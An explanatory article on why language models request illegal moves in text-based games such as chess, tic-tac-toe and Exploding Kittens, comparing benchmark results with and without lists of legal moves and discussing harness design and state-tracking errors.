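# Why language models request illegal moves in games, even when the legal moves are listed

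## What an illegal action request is and how it is counted

Large language models can play games through text. A program describes the position in a prompt, the model writes back an action, and the program carries it out. Models sometimes request actions that the rules forbid, even when the prompt lists every legal action, and sometimes they do so again after the program has rejected a request. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) treats attempting actions that the environment forbids as a general failing of language models that act as agents, distinct from choosing legal but weak actions. Games make this failing easy to study because a short program can compute exactly which actions are legal.

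Tic-tac-toe is enough to show it. A prompt in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) numbers the squares from 1 to 9 and lists the free ones. In its worked example X holds squares 3 and 5, O holds 1 and 2, and O is to move:

```
 O | O | X
 4 | X | 6
 7 | 8 | 9
```

In a game of tic-tac-toe, the prompt lists the available positions as 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The best move is 7, which blocks X's diagonal. Suppose the model answers 5 instead. X already occupies that square, and the rules given in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) treat an attempt to mark an occupied square as an invalid move.

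### Definitions

Let s be the current state of the game, meaning all the information needed to determine what may happen next under the rules. Let A(s) be the legal action set, which contains every action the rules allow in s. In the example, s consists of the four marks and the fact that it is O's turn, and A(s) = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9}. An illegal request is a readable action a from the model that is not in A(s). Whether an action is legal depends on the state, so square 5 was legal until X took it. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) defines tic-tac-toe and three variants of it in these terms, with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for passing from one state to the next, and a reward at the end.

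An action can fall outside A(s) for different reasons. In Othello, players place discs to trap and flip the opponent's. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, distinguish a disc on an occupied square, a disc that is on an empty square but traps nothing, and a move that would have been legal for the other player. They order these violations by how much of the board a player must work out to notice them. A player can tell that a square is occupied by looking at it, but has to check up to eight lines to see that a disc traps nothing.

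A parsing error is a reply from which the program cannot extract any action, such as "somewhere in the bottom row". A legal but bad move is also different from an illegal request. If O plays 8, the program accepts the move and X wins with 7. A move's legality is very weak evidence of its strength. In the chess tests in *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a player that picks at random from the legal moves makes a legal move 100% of the time and finds one of the three best moves 14.8% of the time. Deliberately tampering with the game program, such as by rewriting the stored board, is also separate, because it changes s instead of requesting an action outside A(s).

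Published counts often mix illegal requests with parsing errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) counts replies in the wrong format, coordinates off the board and occupied squares together as invalid moves. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, on a newly written strategy game, and 98% of their free-text decisions were malformed or illegal. At least 75% of the Llama model's failures and 43% of the Ministral model's were illegal requests, because they were readable attempts to train a unit in an occupied city. The combined figure does not show how many of the other failures were illegal.

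*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) counts illegal moves separately from replies that the program could not parse. Across 76 models, the averages per 1,000 moves were about 75 illegal moves and about 123 unparseable replies. Counting both as illegal moves would overstate the number of illegal requests by a factor of 2.6.

### One turn through a harness

The model acts on the game only through a harness, the program that writes the prompts, reads the replies, checks whether moves are legal and handles errors. Lou and colleagues call it the "glue" or "plumbing" between the model and the task.

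A turn begins when the harness takes the current state from the game engine and turns it into a prompt. The prompt's contents vary between studies. Sha and colleagues include the rules, the board and the legal actions, but leave out earlier moves. Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *LMAct*, leave out the rules and show the model the history of the game so far, sometimes preceded by hundreds of expert games. In games with hidden information, the harness must also withhold some information from players. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, run the party game Werewolf, and their harness gives each player only what that player is allowed to know, along with the types of action open to that role in the current phase.

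The model replies, often with some reasoning before the action, and the harness parses the reply. Ruoss and colleagues keep only the text after the keyword "Action:". Kolasani and colleagues search for one of a few command names. If the harness finds nothing, it records a parsing error. If it finds an action, it checks whether that action is in A(s). If so, the engine plays the action and the turn ends.

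If the action is not in A(s), harness designers have chosen quite different consequences:

- **Retry, then forfeit.** Kolasani and colleagues send back a message that names the illegal move and restates the position. A model that fails three times in a row loses the game. Liu and colleagues allow five retries before a forfeit. The grid-game benchmark of 2024 instead keeps a running total for the whole game, and disqualifies a player who exceeds three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or fifteen in Gomoku.
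- **Substitute an action.** Ruoss and colleagues draw one of the legal actions at random and play on. Lucca's referee ends the player's turn. Gao and colleagues fall back on a safe legal action where one exists, and log the failure.

The same illegal request can lose a model the whole game, waste one turn or have almost no effect, depending on the harness. Retries help only if the model changes its answer, since a model that keeps repeating the refused move forfeits when its retries run out. The harness can also distort the count of illegal requests, for instance by rejecting a legal move written in an unexpected format.

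### Writing down chess positions and moves

Much of the evidence comes from chess, which has several written notations. The table shows the same short opening in each notation. White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black does the same, and White moves a knight.

| Notation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) | A position | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |
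| PGN (Portable Game Notation) | The moves of a game | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` |
| UCI (Universal Chess Interface) | One move, as start square and end square | `g1f3` |
| SAN (Standard Algebraic Notation) | One move, as piece and end square | `Nf3` |

The first field of the FEN string lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move (here `b` for Black), the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

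The choice of notation affects how hard it is to find a legal move. FEN gives the position of the pieces, while PGN gives only the moves that led to it, so a reader has to replay the game to know the position. Move notation also affects whether the parser accepts an answer. Liu and colleagues ask for UCI but also accept SAN, whereas Ruoss and colleagues deliberately reject actions that are right in substance but wrong in format. A model that answers `Nf3` where the harness expects `g1f3` would pass in the first design and fail in the second, even though it understands chess equally well in both.

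### With and without a legal list

A legal list is A(s) written out for the model. Experiments compare giving the model no list, letting it ask for one, and including one in every prompt. Kolasani and colleagues tested all three conditions in the same harness. By default, the model chooses among three commands, `get_current_board`, `get_legal_moves` and `make_move`, so it sees the legal moves only if it asks for them. One variant removes `get_legal_moves` and includes the list in the prompt. Another removes the command and provides no list.

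The default drawing of the board does not show castling rights or en passant captures, which a player without a list needs to know, so the harness gives the position in FEN in the no-list variant. The fair baseline for that variant is therefore the run with a FEN board and a list on request, not the default run. The middle condition also tests both whether the model asks for the list and how it uses it.

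Other designs are less suited to isolating the effect of listing the legal moves. Liu and colleagues made the list an optional line in their prompts, which allows a clean comparison on single positions, but in their full tournament most models played only with the list because they could not play effectively without it. Ruoss and colleagues chose whether to show the legal actions for each model and task, according to which worked better in a preliminary test, so their best scores come from a mixture of conditions. Lou and colleagues deleted the "Available Moves" hints from some of their games, reasoning that many real tasks do not tell an agent what it may do.

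### What a legal move requires

When the prompt lists the legal moves, making a legal move requires only instruction following. The model has to pick one entry and write it in the requested format. Someone who had never heard of tic-tac-toe could make a legal move, though perhaps a poor one, by answering with any number from the list "4, 6, 7, 8, 9".

When the prompt doesn't list the legal moves, the model needs a world model, an internal representation of the game's state and rules that it can use to predict which moves are possible. It has to know which squares are taken and that it can't play on them. If the prompt gives the moves so far but no board, the model must first work out the current state from those moves, which is called state tracking. Instruction following still matters, because a legal move in an unreadable reply counts as a parsing error.

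An internal model of the board does not guarantee legal play. Cao and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on the move sequences of 20 million random legal games. A simple classifier can identify what is on each square from the network's internal activations with about 99% accuracy, yet 115 of 1,000 games the network generated contained an illegal move. The classifier's accuracy shows that the network contains information about the board, but not whether it uses that information every time it chooses a move.

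An illegal request is hard to interpret even when the prompt lists every legal move, A(s). Missing information cannot explain the request, but the model may have not followed the instruction to use the list, or it may have relied on an incorrect representation of the board.

### Requests, turns and games

The illegal rate is the share of requested actions that are illegal, and its value depends on whether it is counted per request, per turn or per game. Suppose a model plays one game of ten turns. On nine turns its first request is legal, and on the tenth it makes two illegal requests before a legal one. Two of its twelve requests are illegal, so the rate is 17% per request. One of the ten turns includes an illegal request, so the rate is 10% per turn, and because the only game includes an illegal request, the rate is 100% per game.

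*LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test on the dice game Ludo, reports the share of single positions in which a model's output was not a legal move. It ranges from under 1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to about 40% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Lou and colleagues cite a different measure, the share of losses caused by illegal moves, which was 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a 2025 chess competition. This share can be high even when the illegal rate per turn is low, because a long game gives a model many turns in which to make an illegal move.

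If the chance of an illegal request on each turn is p, and turns are independent, the chance that a game of n turns has no illegal requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 40, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33. Forty turns is a realistic length, as the chess games of Ruoss and colleagues average 38 steps.

| Illegal rate per turn | Chance of at least one illegal request in 40 turns |
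|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 98.5% |

A model that requests a legal action on 99% of its turns will thus make at least one illegal request in about a third of its games. To keep that share below 5%, it would have to make illegal requests on no more than roughly 0.13% of its turns.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. In *LUDOBENCH*, the model Qwen-Plus requested illegal moves in 4% of positions overall but in 43% of those where the dice would carry a piece past the finish. If errors cluster in particular games as well as in particular positions, fewer games are affected than the formula predicts. With an average of 1% per turn over 40 turns, the share of games with an illegal request could be anywhere from 1%, if those games consist entirely of illegal requests, to 40%, if no game has more than one. Lucca similarly notes that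 confidence intervals are too narrow when they treat every decision as independent.

When the rate changes over the course of a game, the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the rate on turn t. Cao and colleagues use this version for OthelloGPT. Their 115 faulty games in 1,000 correspond to an average of about 0.2% per move. The paper's main text describes a curve that reaches 7.1% near the end of the game as the probability of an illegal move at that point, but its appendix defines the same curve as cumulative over the game so far.

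## What happens when the legal actions are listed

Listing the legal moves prevents most illegal requests. In a chess tournament between language models from 2025, it cut the share of requests that were illegal by roughly 90% or more, but nearly every model still requested some illegal moves. In a 2026 study of a card game, one model made almost no illegal requests and another made none.

### Single chess positions

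The most complete comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who evaluated 13 language models in four modes of play. In Blitz and Standard, the prompt gives the position in FEN and lets the model reason before it answers. Blitz is for ordinary models, and Standard is for reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. Bullet gives the same position but rejects any reply that contains reasoning. In Blindfold, the model has to work out the position using only a conversation with one move per turn. In every mode, the prompt can include a list of the legal moves in UCI notation.

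This comparison used 1,000 positions from tournament games. Each model was asked for one move per position. The comparison measured how often the move was legal and how often it was among the three that the chess engine Stockfish rated highest. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Mode | Legal, with list | Legal, no list | Top three, with list | Top three, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
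| o3 | Standard | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Standard | 100.0% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blitz | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Blitz | 89.8% | 64.2% | 24.9% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Blitz | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | Blitz | 59.3% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

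Every model chose legal moves more often when given the list. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had little to gain, because it chose a legal move 98% of the time without the list. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, went from 9.8% to 96.2%, so most of its illegal requests without the list came from not being able to work out which moves were legal.

Listing the legal moves changes how the models rank. Qwen3-235B-A22B has about thirty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and found a legal move more than six times as often without a list. With a list, it did worse than Qwen3-8B, at 89.8% against 96.2%. Finding legal moves and choosing from a list of them look like separate abilities.

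The same separation appears in a model that Liu and colleagues trained themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B on written chess discussion and on good moves by stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded readable, legal and strong moves. Without a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 9.8% to 66.3% after the first stage and 87.6% after the second. With a list, it rose from 96.2% to 96.9%, then fell to 92.9%. The fall may be partly an artefact of the test positions. The researchers used the finished model to grade their difficulty and labelled 598 of the 1,000 as hard because it never found a top-three move there in eight tries, so the test leans towards positions that this model handles badly. Still, training greatly improved the model's chess knowledge without visibly improving how well it chose from the list.

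Without a list of legal moves, some reasoning models had much lower legal rates in Blindfold mode, which takes away the board, than in Standard mode. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 82.5% in Standard and 44.6% in Blindfold, and that of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking was 90.7% and 43.6%. With a list, taking away the board should not affect legality at all, because a model can copy any entry. The drops were much smaller, but DeepSeek-R1 still fell from 100.0% to 94.7%, and the Doubao model from 99.8% to 97.8%.

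### More legal moves, but not always better ones

A model that plays more legal moves does not necessarily play more good ones. In an extra test of GPT-4.1 in Blitz mode, Liu and colleagues varied both the list of legal moves and the record of earlier moves.

| Earlier moves in the prompt | Legal, with list | Legal, no list | Top three, with list | Top three, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 68.4% | 25.0% | 28.4% |
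| In UCI notation | 97.2% | 70.2% | 29.0% | 26.2% |
| In PGN notation | 97.0% | 75.4% | 28.7% | 34.5% |

Listing the legal moves raised the legal rate from 68.4–75.4% to 97.0–98.2%, regardless of the history. The share of top-three moves rose slightly in one condition and fell in the other two. On a test of 1,000 positions, two percentages of this size can differ by about four points through chance, and only the fall from 34.5% to 28.7% was larger than that.

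In the main test, GPT-4.1 chose a top-three move in 29.3% of positions without a list of legal moves and 25.9% with one. Even an unchanged share would have been odd, because without the list the model failed to give a legal move in 28.4% of positions. A random legal move is in the top three 14.8% of the time, so replacing only those failures with random legal moves would have raised the share to 33.5%. With the list, GPT-4.1 was probably choosing worse moves in some positions where it would have found a legal one by itself.

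Chess puzzles show much more clearly that listing the legal moves can hurt performance. Liu and colleagues gave the models 1,008 puzzles and counted one as solved only if every move matched the solution. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% without a list of legal moves and 7.2% with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19.9% without the list and 14.0% with it. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps that large on so many puzzles. Every move in a solved puzzle is legal, so the list must have changed some moves that were already legal and correct.

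Other models did benefit from a list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of top-three moves rose from 18.2% to 26.1%, almost exactly in proportion to its legal rate. About 26% of its legal moves were in the top three in both conditions. DeepSeek-R1 and both of the original Qwen3 models in the first table also chose more top moves with a list. The GPT-4.1 result therefore applies to one model and doesn't show that lists in general fail to improve play.

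Liu and colleagues suggest that listing the legal moves can discourage analysis. In one example, Qwen3-235B-A22B received an opening position with 37 legal moves and immediately answered with a pawn push. Without the list, it compared several candidates and chose a bishop move that the researchers consider better. They report the same behavior in DeepSeek-V3, but give examples rather than a count. Qwen3-235B-A22B also chose more top moves overall with the list, so any loss of analysis was smaller than the gain from avoiding illegal moves. In Bullet mode, where GPT-4.1 is not allowed to reason with or without the list, its share of top-three moves was still lower with the list (25.0% against 28.7%), although the gap could be chance.

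Listing the legal moves changes a model's choices even in positions where it did not need help. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4.1 and Gemini simply ignore the list. Any explanation of their remaining illegal requests must therefore apply to models that do respond to the list.

### Illegal rates in whole games

The single-position test reports only how many moves were legal, so it is a poor source for exact illegal rates. It also seems to treat unreadable replies differently from the tournament. When the legal moves were listed, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on single positions, but in tournament games the harness could not parse 30.8% of its replies. The tournament results count illegal requests and parsing errors separately, each as a share of all replies, including retries.

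The tournament covers 25 combinations of model and mode with a list. Their median illegal rate is 1.6% per request. Liu and colleagues consider rates above 5% with a list to be a cause for concern, and three combinations exceed that level:

- Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small coding model, in Blitz: 43.5%
- DeepSeek-V3 in Blindfold: 9.4%
- Doubao-1.5-Pro in Blitz: 5.9%

The lowest rate was 0.0%, for a chess-trained version of Seed-Coder. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking had a rate of 0.3% in Standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.5% in Standard, and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.5% in Blitz.

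Several models played in the same mode both with and without a list. The last two columns of the table show how many games each model forfeited after using up its retries.

| Model | Mode | Illegal rate per request, with list | Illegal rate per request, no list | Forfeits, with list | Forfeits, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Blitz | 0.5% | 40.8% | 5 of 174 games | 14 of 48 games |
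| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blindfold | 1.3% | 24.7% | 0 of 30 | 14 of 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | 1.6% | 18.4% | 12 of 182 | 34 of 106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0 of 18 | 11 of 28 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Standard | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0 of 60 | 9 of 36 |

The drop is large for every model, from a factor of 11 for GPT-4.1 to about 80 for DeepSeek-V3. Forfeits also fell sharply, although unreadable replies contribute to them too. GPT-4.1 found no more top moves with a list than without one, but it earned a slightly higher tournament rating (1686 against 1623), perhaps because it avoided forfeits. The uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap.

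Even GPT-4.1's rate of 1.6% would put at least one illegal request in about 48% of games of 40 requests, if errors were independent.

Chess ability does not predict which models make these errors. Qwen3-8B rarely produces a legal move without a list, but with one its illegal-move rate in Blitz was 1.3%, compared with 1.6% for GPT-4.1, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.6% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. If the remaining errors came only from a poor grasp of the position, Qwen3-8B should have had one of the highest rates.

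Results were mixed when the prompt left out the board. With the legal moves listed, DeepSeek-V3's illegal-move rate rose from 0.5% in Blitz to 9.4% in Blindfold, and GPT-4.1's rose from 1.6% to 3.7%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 1.8% to 1.3%. The Blindfold prompt also puts the list at the end of a long conversation full of earlier moves, so either difference could be responsible for the increase in the first two models.

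Some reasoning models gave unreadable replies far more often than they requested illegal moves. When the legal moves were listed, the harness failed to parse 31.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies in Standard mode, about sixty times its rate of illegal requests.

### The number of options and the stage of the game

A long list might be harder to use than a short one. Liu and colleagues broke down the tournament's errors by the number of legal moves and by how far into the game they occurred.

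| Legal moves available | Illegal rate per request |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2.73% |
| 10–20 | 2.09% |
| 20–30 | 2.75% |
| 30 or more | 4.83% |

| Move range | Illegal rate per request |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | 5.38% |
| 40–80 | 3.18% |
| 80–120 | 1.90% |
| 120–160 | 1.41% |
| 160 or more | 1.79% |

The rates are highest early in the game and when there are many legal moves. The researchers conclude that endgames are simpler and that a larger set of options makes errors more likely. But they do not say whether these figures cover games with a list of legal moves, games without one, or both, which greatly affects how to interpret them.

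If the figures pool games with and without a list, much of the pattern could come from the mix of games. Games without a list tended to end early, often by forfeit. DeepSeek-V3's wins without a list took 8 moves on average and its losses 11, whereas its draws with a list lasted 87. Many early moves would then come from games without a list, where illegal rates are many times higher, and almost all late moves would come from games with one. The illegal rate would fall as games went on even if no model's behaviour changed. The breakdown by number of legal moves would have the same problem, because positions with many legal moves are more common in the first half of a game.

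The figures therefore do not show that long lists cause illegal requests. The same breakdown for games with a list alone would be a much better test, preferably done separately for each model. Even then, the effect of the number of legal moves would be hard to separate from that of the position's complexity. A cleaner experiment would keep the position fixed and vary how many of its legal moves are listed.

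### Models of 2024

Ruoss and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the first o1 reasoning models. Their six tasks included chess against a weakened version of Stockfish. When they listed the legal actions, the list came right after the current position. An optional instruction to reason briefly before answering also included the sentence "Check that the chosen action is in the set of legal moves."

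The models often produced illegal chess moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones. Showing them more games by an expert player did not help.

This is good evidence that models requested illegal moves in 2024 even when the prompt listed the legal ones, but weak evidence about how much a list helps, because each model received the list only on tasks where a preliminary test favoured it. The same test determined whether the prompt included the instruction to reason, so a model could receive the list without the sentence telling it to check, or receive neither.

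Models rarely requested illegal actions in the Atari game Phoenix, but a list of legal actions doesn't explain this. All five models tested on Phoenix scored best with no list and no reasoning, so the main results come from prompts without a list. Adding only the list lowered the average score of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 42.8 to 8.1 and that of o1 from 29.0 to 23.0. As in the chess puzzles, a list could make play worse in a task where legality was not the main difficulty.

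Crossword prompts never included a list of legal actions, because it would have had to contain every word of the right length. The illegal rates also include badly formatted actions and empty replies from reasoning models that ran out of tokens, some of which would count as parsing errors in this report. The chess results are therefore stronger evidence that models of 2024 often failed to name a legal move from a list than they are for any particular rate of failure.

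### A card game with almost no illegal requests

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) mainly studies agents trained by self-play on the card game Exploding Kittens. Two players take turns playing cards and drawing from a shuffled deck, and whoever draws the Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. The study also tests two language models with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of which played 4,400 games. At every decision, the test harness gave the model a text version of what the trained agents see and the same list of legal moves that those agents receive.

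If a reply was unreadable or named an illegal move, the harness recorded the failure and substituted a random legal move without prompting the model again. Every reply from both models was readable. Qwen3-30B-A3B requested no illegal moves, and Gemma-4-31B requested only 21 over its 135,319 decisions, a rate of 0.016%. Gemma made about 31 decisions per game, so at most about 0.5% of its games contained an error.

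Both models almost always chose legal moves, but neither played well. Qwen3-30B-A3B won exactly half its games against an opponent that moved at random, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. Against the trained agents, they won 10.5% and 13.3%. One weakness was their use of the Attack card, which passes a player's turns to the opponent. A player who already owes extra turns can use it to pass them all on and add two more, which Ananda Kumar describes as the strongest move of its kind in the game. Although the prompt explained this rule, Gemma did this with 3.7% of its Attack cards and Qwen with 0.6%, compared with 31.9% for the trained agents. A random player did it 5.5–6.8% of the time.

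Models that are not at the frontier and that play a game badly can thus still request legal moves almost every time. This rules out any explanation based on a general inability of language models to keep to a list. It also suggests that models don't need strategic skill to keep their requests legal.

### What might explain the difference

In Blitz chess with the legal moves listed, 1.6% of GPT-4.1's requests were illegal, a hundred times Gemma's rate in the card game. Part of that gap comes from how the harnesses handle retries. The chess harness allows five retries, so one turn can add up to six illegal requests to the total, while the card-game harness allows none, so a turn can add only one. This difference explains a factor of six at most.

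Another possible reason is that the models are newer. This may well matter for Gemma, but the case is harder to make for Qwen. Qwen3-30B-A3B made no illegal requests, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model of the same generation, had an illegal rate of 3.6% with a list in Blitz chess. Neither a later generation nor greater size can explain the smaller model's better result.

The two Qwen models did differ in whether they reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues ran theirs without extended reasoning, whereas Ananda Kumar describes reasoning traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B about the odds of the next draw. Reasoning first could let a model check its choice against the list. The chess results partly fit this, because most reasoning models in Standard mode had low illegal-move rates with a list. But the rates were still 1.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.4% for Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, so reasoning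 did not bring chess close to the level of the card game.

The remaining difference is in the games themselves. The card game has 186 possible actions, only some of which are legal at any moment, but Ananda Kumar does not report how long the list usually is. Chess lists are often long. The examples that Liu and colleagues print contain 37 moves in an opening and 19 in an endgame. The entries also look alike. In UCI notation they are codes such as `a2a3`, `a2a4`, `b2b3` and `b2b4`, and changing one character can make a legal move illegal. A model also has more to draw on in chess besides the list, including the position, the earlier moves and the many games in its training text, any of which could suggest a move that looks natural but is illegal.

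The content of the list can also matter. In the Werewolf games run by Gao and colleagues, the prompt lists only types of action, such as voting or poisoning, but the player also has to name a target, so the model must work out for itself which targets are legal. In a second ballot after a tie, for instance, voting is legal but a vote for a particular person may be illegal. An illegal request in such a game is weaker evidence about a model's ability to follow a list than the same error in chess, where each entry is a complete move.

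None of these comparisons separates the effect of the game from the effects of list length, notation and reasoning. The best test would have one model play both games through the same harness, with lists of the same length. Until someone runs it, the chess and card-game rates are best treated as separate findings. The chess rates also come from 2025 models that have since been replaced. They show that those models requested illegal moves even when given a complete list of legal ones, but they can't tell us how often current frontier models do so.

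## The view that the model has lost track of the game

One explanation for illegal requests is that the model represents the position incorrectly, and the move it requests would be legal if that representation were right. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) describes a position in which White has a pawn one step from promotion but is in check, so the only legal moves are those that end the check. GPT-3.5 requested the pawn promotion, and GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, requested a knight capture. Both models missed the check, without which the promotion would have been an obvious move.

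This view explains why illegal requests become more common when the prompt leaves out the board, when the position looks strange, and when the game hides information from the players. Each of these makes it harder for the model to keep track of the game. The view also explains why listing the legal moves prevents most illegal requests, since the list supplies what the model has failed to work out.

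Let s again be the true state, and let ŝ be the model's representation of it. On this view, the model requests an action that is in A(ŝ) but not in A(s). A model can also represent the state correctly but get the rules wrong, and so choose from a mistaken set Â(s). Either fault can lead to the same request. GPT-3.5 may have misread where the attacking piece stood, or it may have read the board correctly and failed to apply the rule about check. Distinguishing the two faults requires separate tests of whether a model can read a position, update it after a move, and apply the rules to it.

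### Reading the position

Liu and colleagues ran a small test of how well models read a chess position. In 200 trials, they gave each model a position and the name of one square, and asked which piece stood there and what legal moves it had. Some trials were traps in which the square was empty or held a piece whose side was not to move, so the right answer was no legal moves. The reasoning models o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got nearly everything right, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did fairly well.

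Even so, DeepSeek-R1 failed to choose a legal move in 17.5% of positions when it was given the board but no list of legal moves. Answering a question about one square is evidently easier than choosing a move when given the whole board.

Pleiss and colleagues tested whether models do worse when the board looks unfamiliar. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- **Common openings.** Each position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, so the models have very likely seen it in training.
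- **Random play.** Each position follows ten random legal moves by each side and does not appear in the database.
- **Random placement.** The researchers put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, and kept only valid positions.

The prompt contained the position in FEN and a request for one move, but no list of legal moves. The table shows how often each model failed to give a legal move. The GPT rows use answers in UCI notation, and the other two rows use SAN.

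| Model | Common openings | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The researchers queried the GPT models in September and October 2025 and the other two in March 2026. In standard algebraic notation (SAN), every GPT model with little or no reasoning failed on at least 70% of the randomly placed positions. The rules of chess are the same in all three sets of positions, so a player who had fully learned them might need more time on an unfamiliar board but should not make more illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues therefore regard the rise in illegal moves as stronger evidence of poor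 generalization than the decline in move quality.

Some of these failures are parsing errors. Claude hit a 1,024-token limit on 200 of the 500 randomly placed positions because it began to reason in prose, although the prompt asked for a short structured answer. Excluding the cut-off replies lowers its failure rate from 72.0% to 54.3%, though the remaining positions may be easier.

A model can largely correct whatever goes wrong on an unfamiliar board by reasoning at length. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two sets and cut its rate in the third from 65.0% to 12.4%. It used about 17,000 tokens on each randomly placed position, compared with 3,400 on a common opening.

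One possible cause is tokenization, which splits text into the units that a model processes. The FEN string for a common opening may be split into familiar units, and the string for a random position into unusual ones. The model would then have trouble reading the random position, even before it had to apply any rules. Pleiss and colleagues raise this possibility but tested only FEN, so it remains a guess.

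Models also misjudge whether a position is possible. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions. The share of 500 illegal positions that were rejected ranged from 44.2% to 96.0% across models. Another set contained positions without pawns, rotated by 180 degrees. Only pawns have a fixed direction, so the rotated positions were as legal as the originals, but the models often declared them illegal.

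These models accept impossible boards and reject possible ones, which suggests that they judge legality partly by how normal a position looks. This is indirect evidence about illegal moves, though, because a model could be poor at recognizing impossible positions and still find legal moves in ordinary ones.

### Updating the position after each move

When the prompt gives only the moves so far, the model has to rebuild the position, and one mistake can make every later position wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the same 1,000 positions with a visible board and without one (Blindfold mode), so comparing the two measures this effect fairly directly. When the prompt didn't list the legal moves, DeepSeek-R1's share of legal moves fell by almost half without the board. The Blindfold conversations averaged 47 turns, which gave the model many chances to make a mistake.

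Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested updating the game state separately from applying the rules to find legal actions. They gave four models the complete rules of 35 games, written in a formal logic language that a program can interpret exactly. In separate tasks, the models had to give the state after a single turn, every legal action in a given state, and the state after five turns from the start of the game. An answer counted as exact only if it contained every correct fact and no others.

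| Model | State after one turn | All legal actions | State after five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% |

Small errors add up over several turns. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 95.6% chance of getting each turn right, it would reach the correct state after five turns about 80% of the time (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80). Its actual rate was a little lower, at 73.4%, but the five-turn task also required it to work out the starting state from the rules, which gave it another chance to go wrong.

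A model can keep track of the game and still give a wrong answer. In the game Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an exact five-turn state only 30% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. Świechowski and colleagues found that the stronger model had often identified all the right facts but put its brackets in the wrong places, so the program could not read the answer. A harness that recorded only success or failure would have made these formatting errors look like a serious failure of state tracking.

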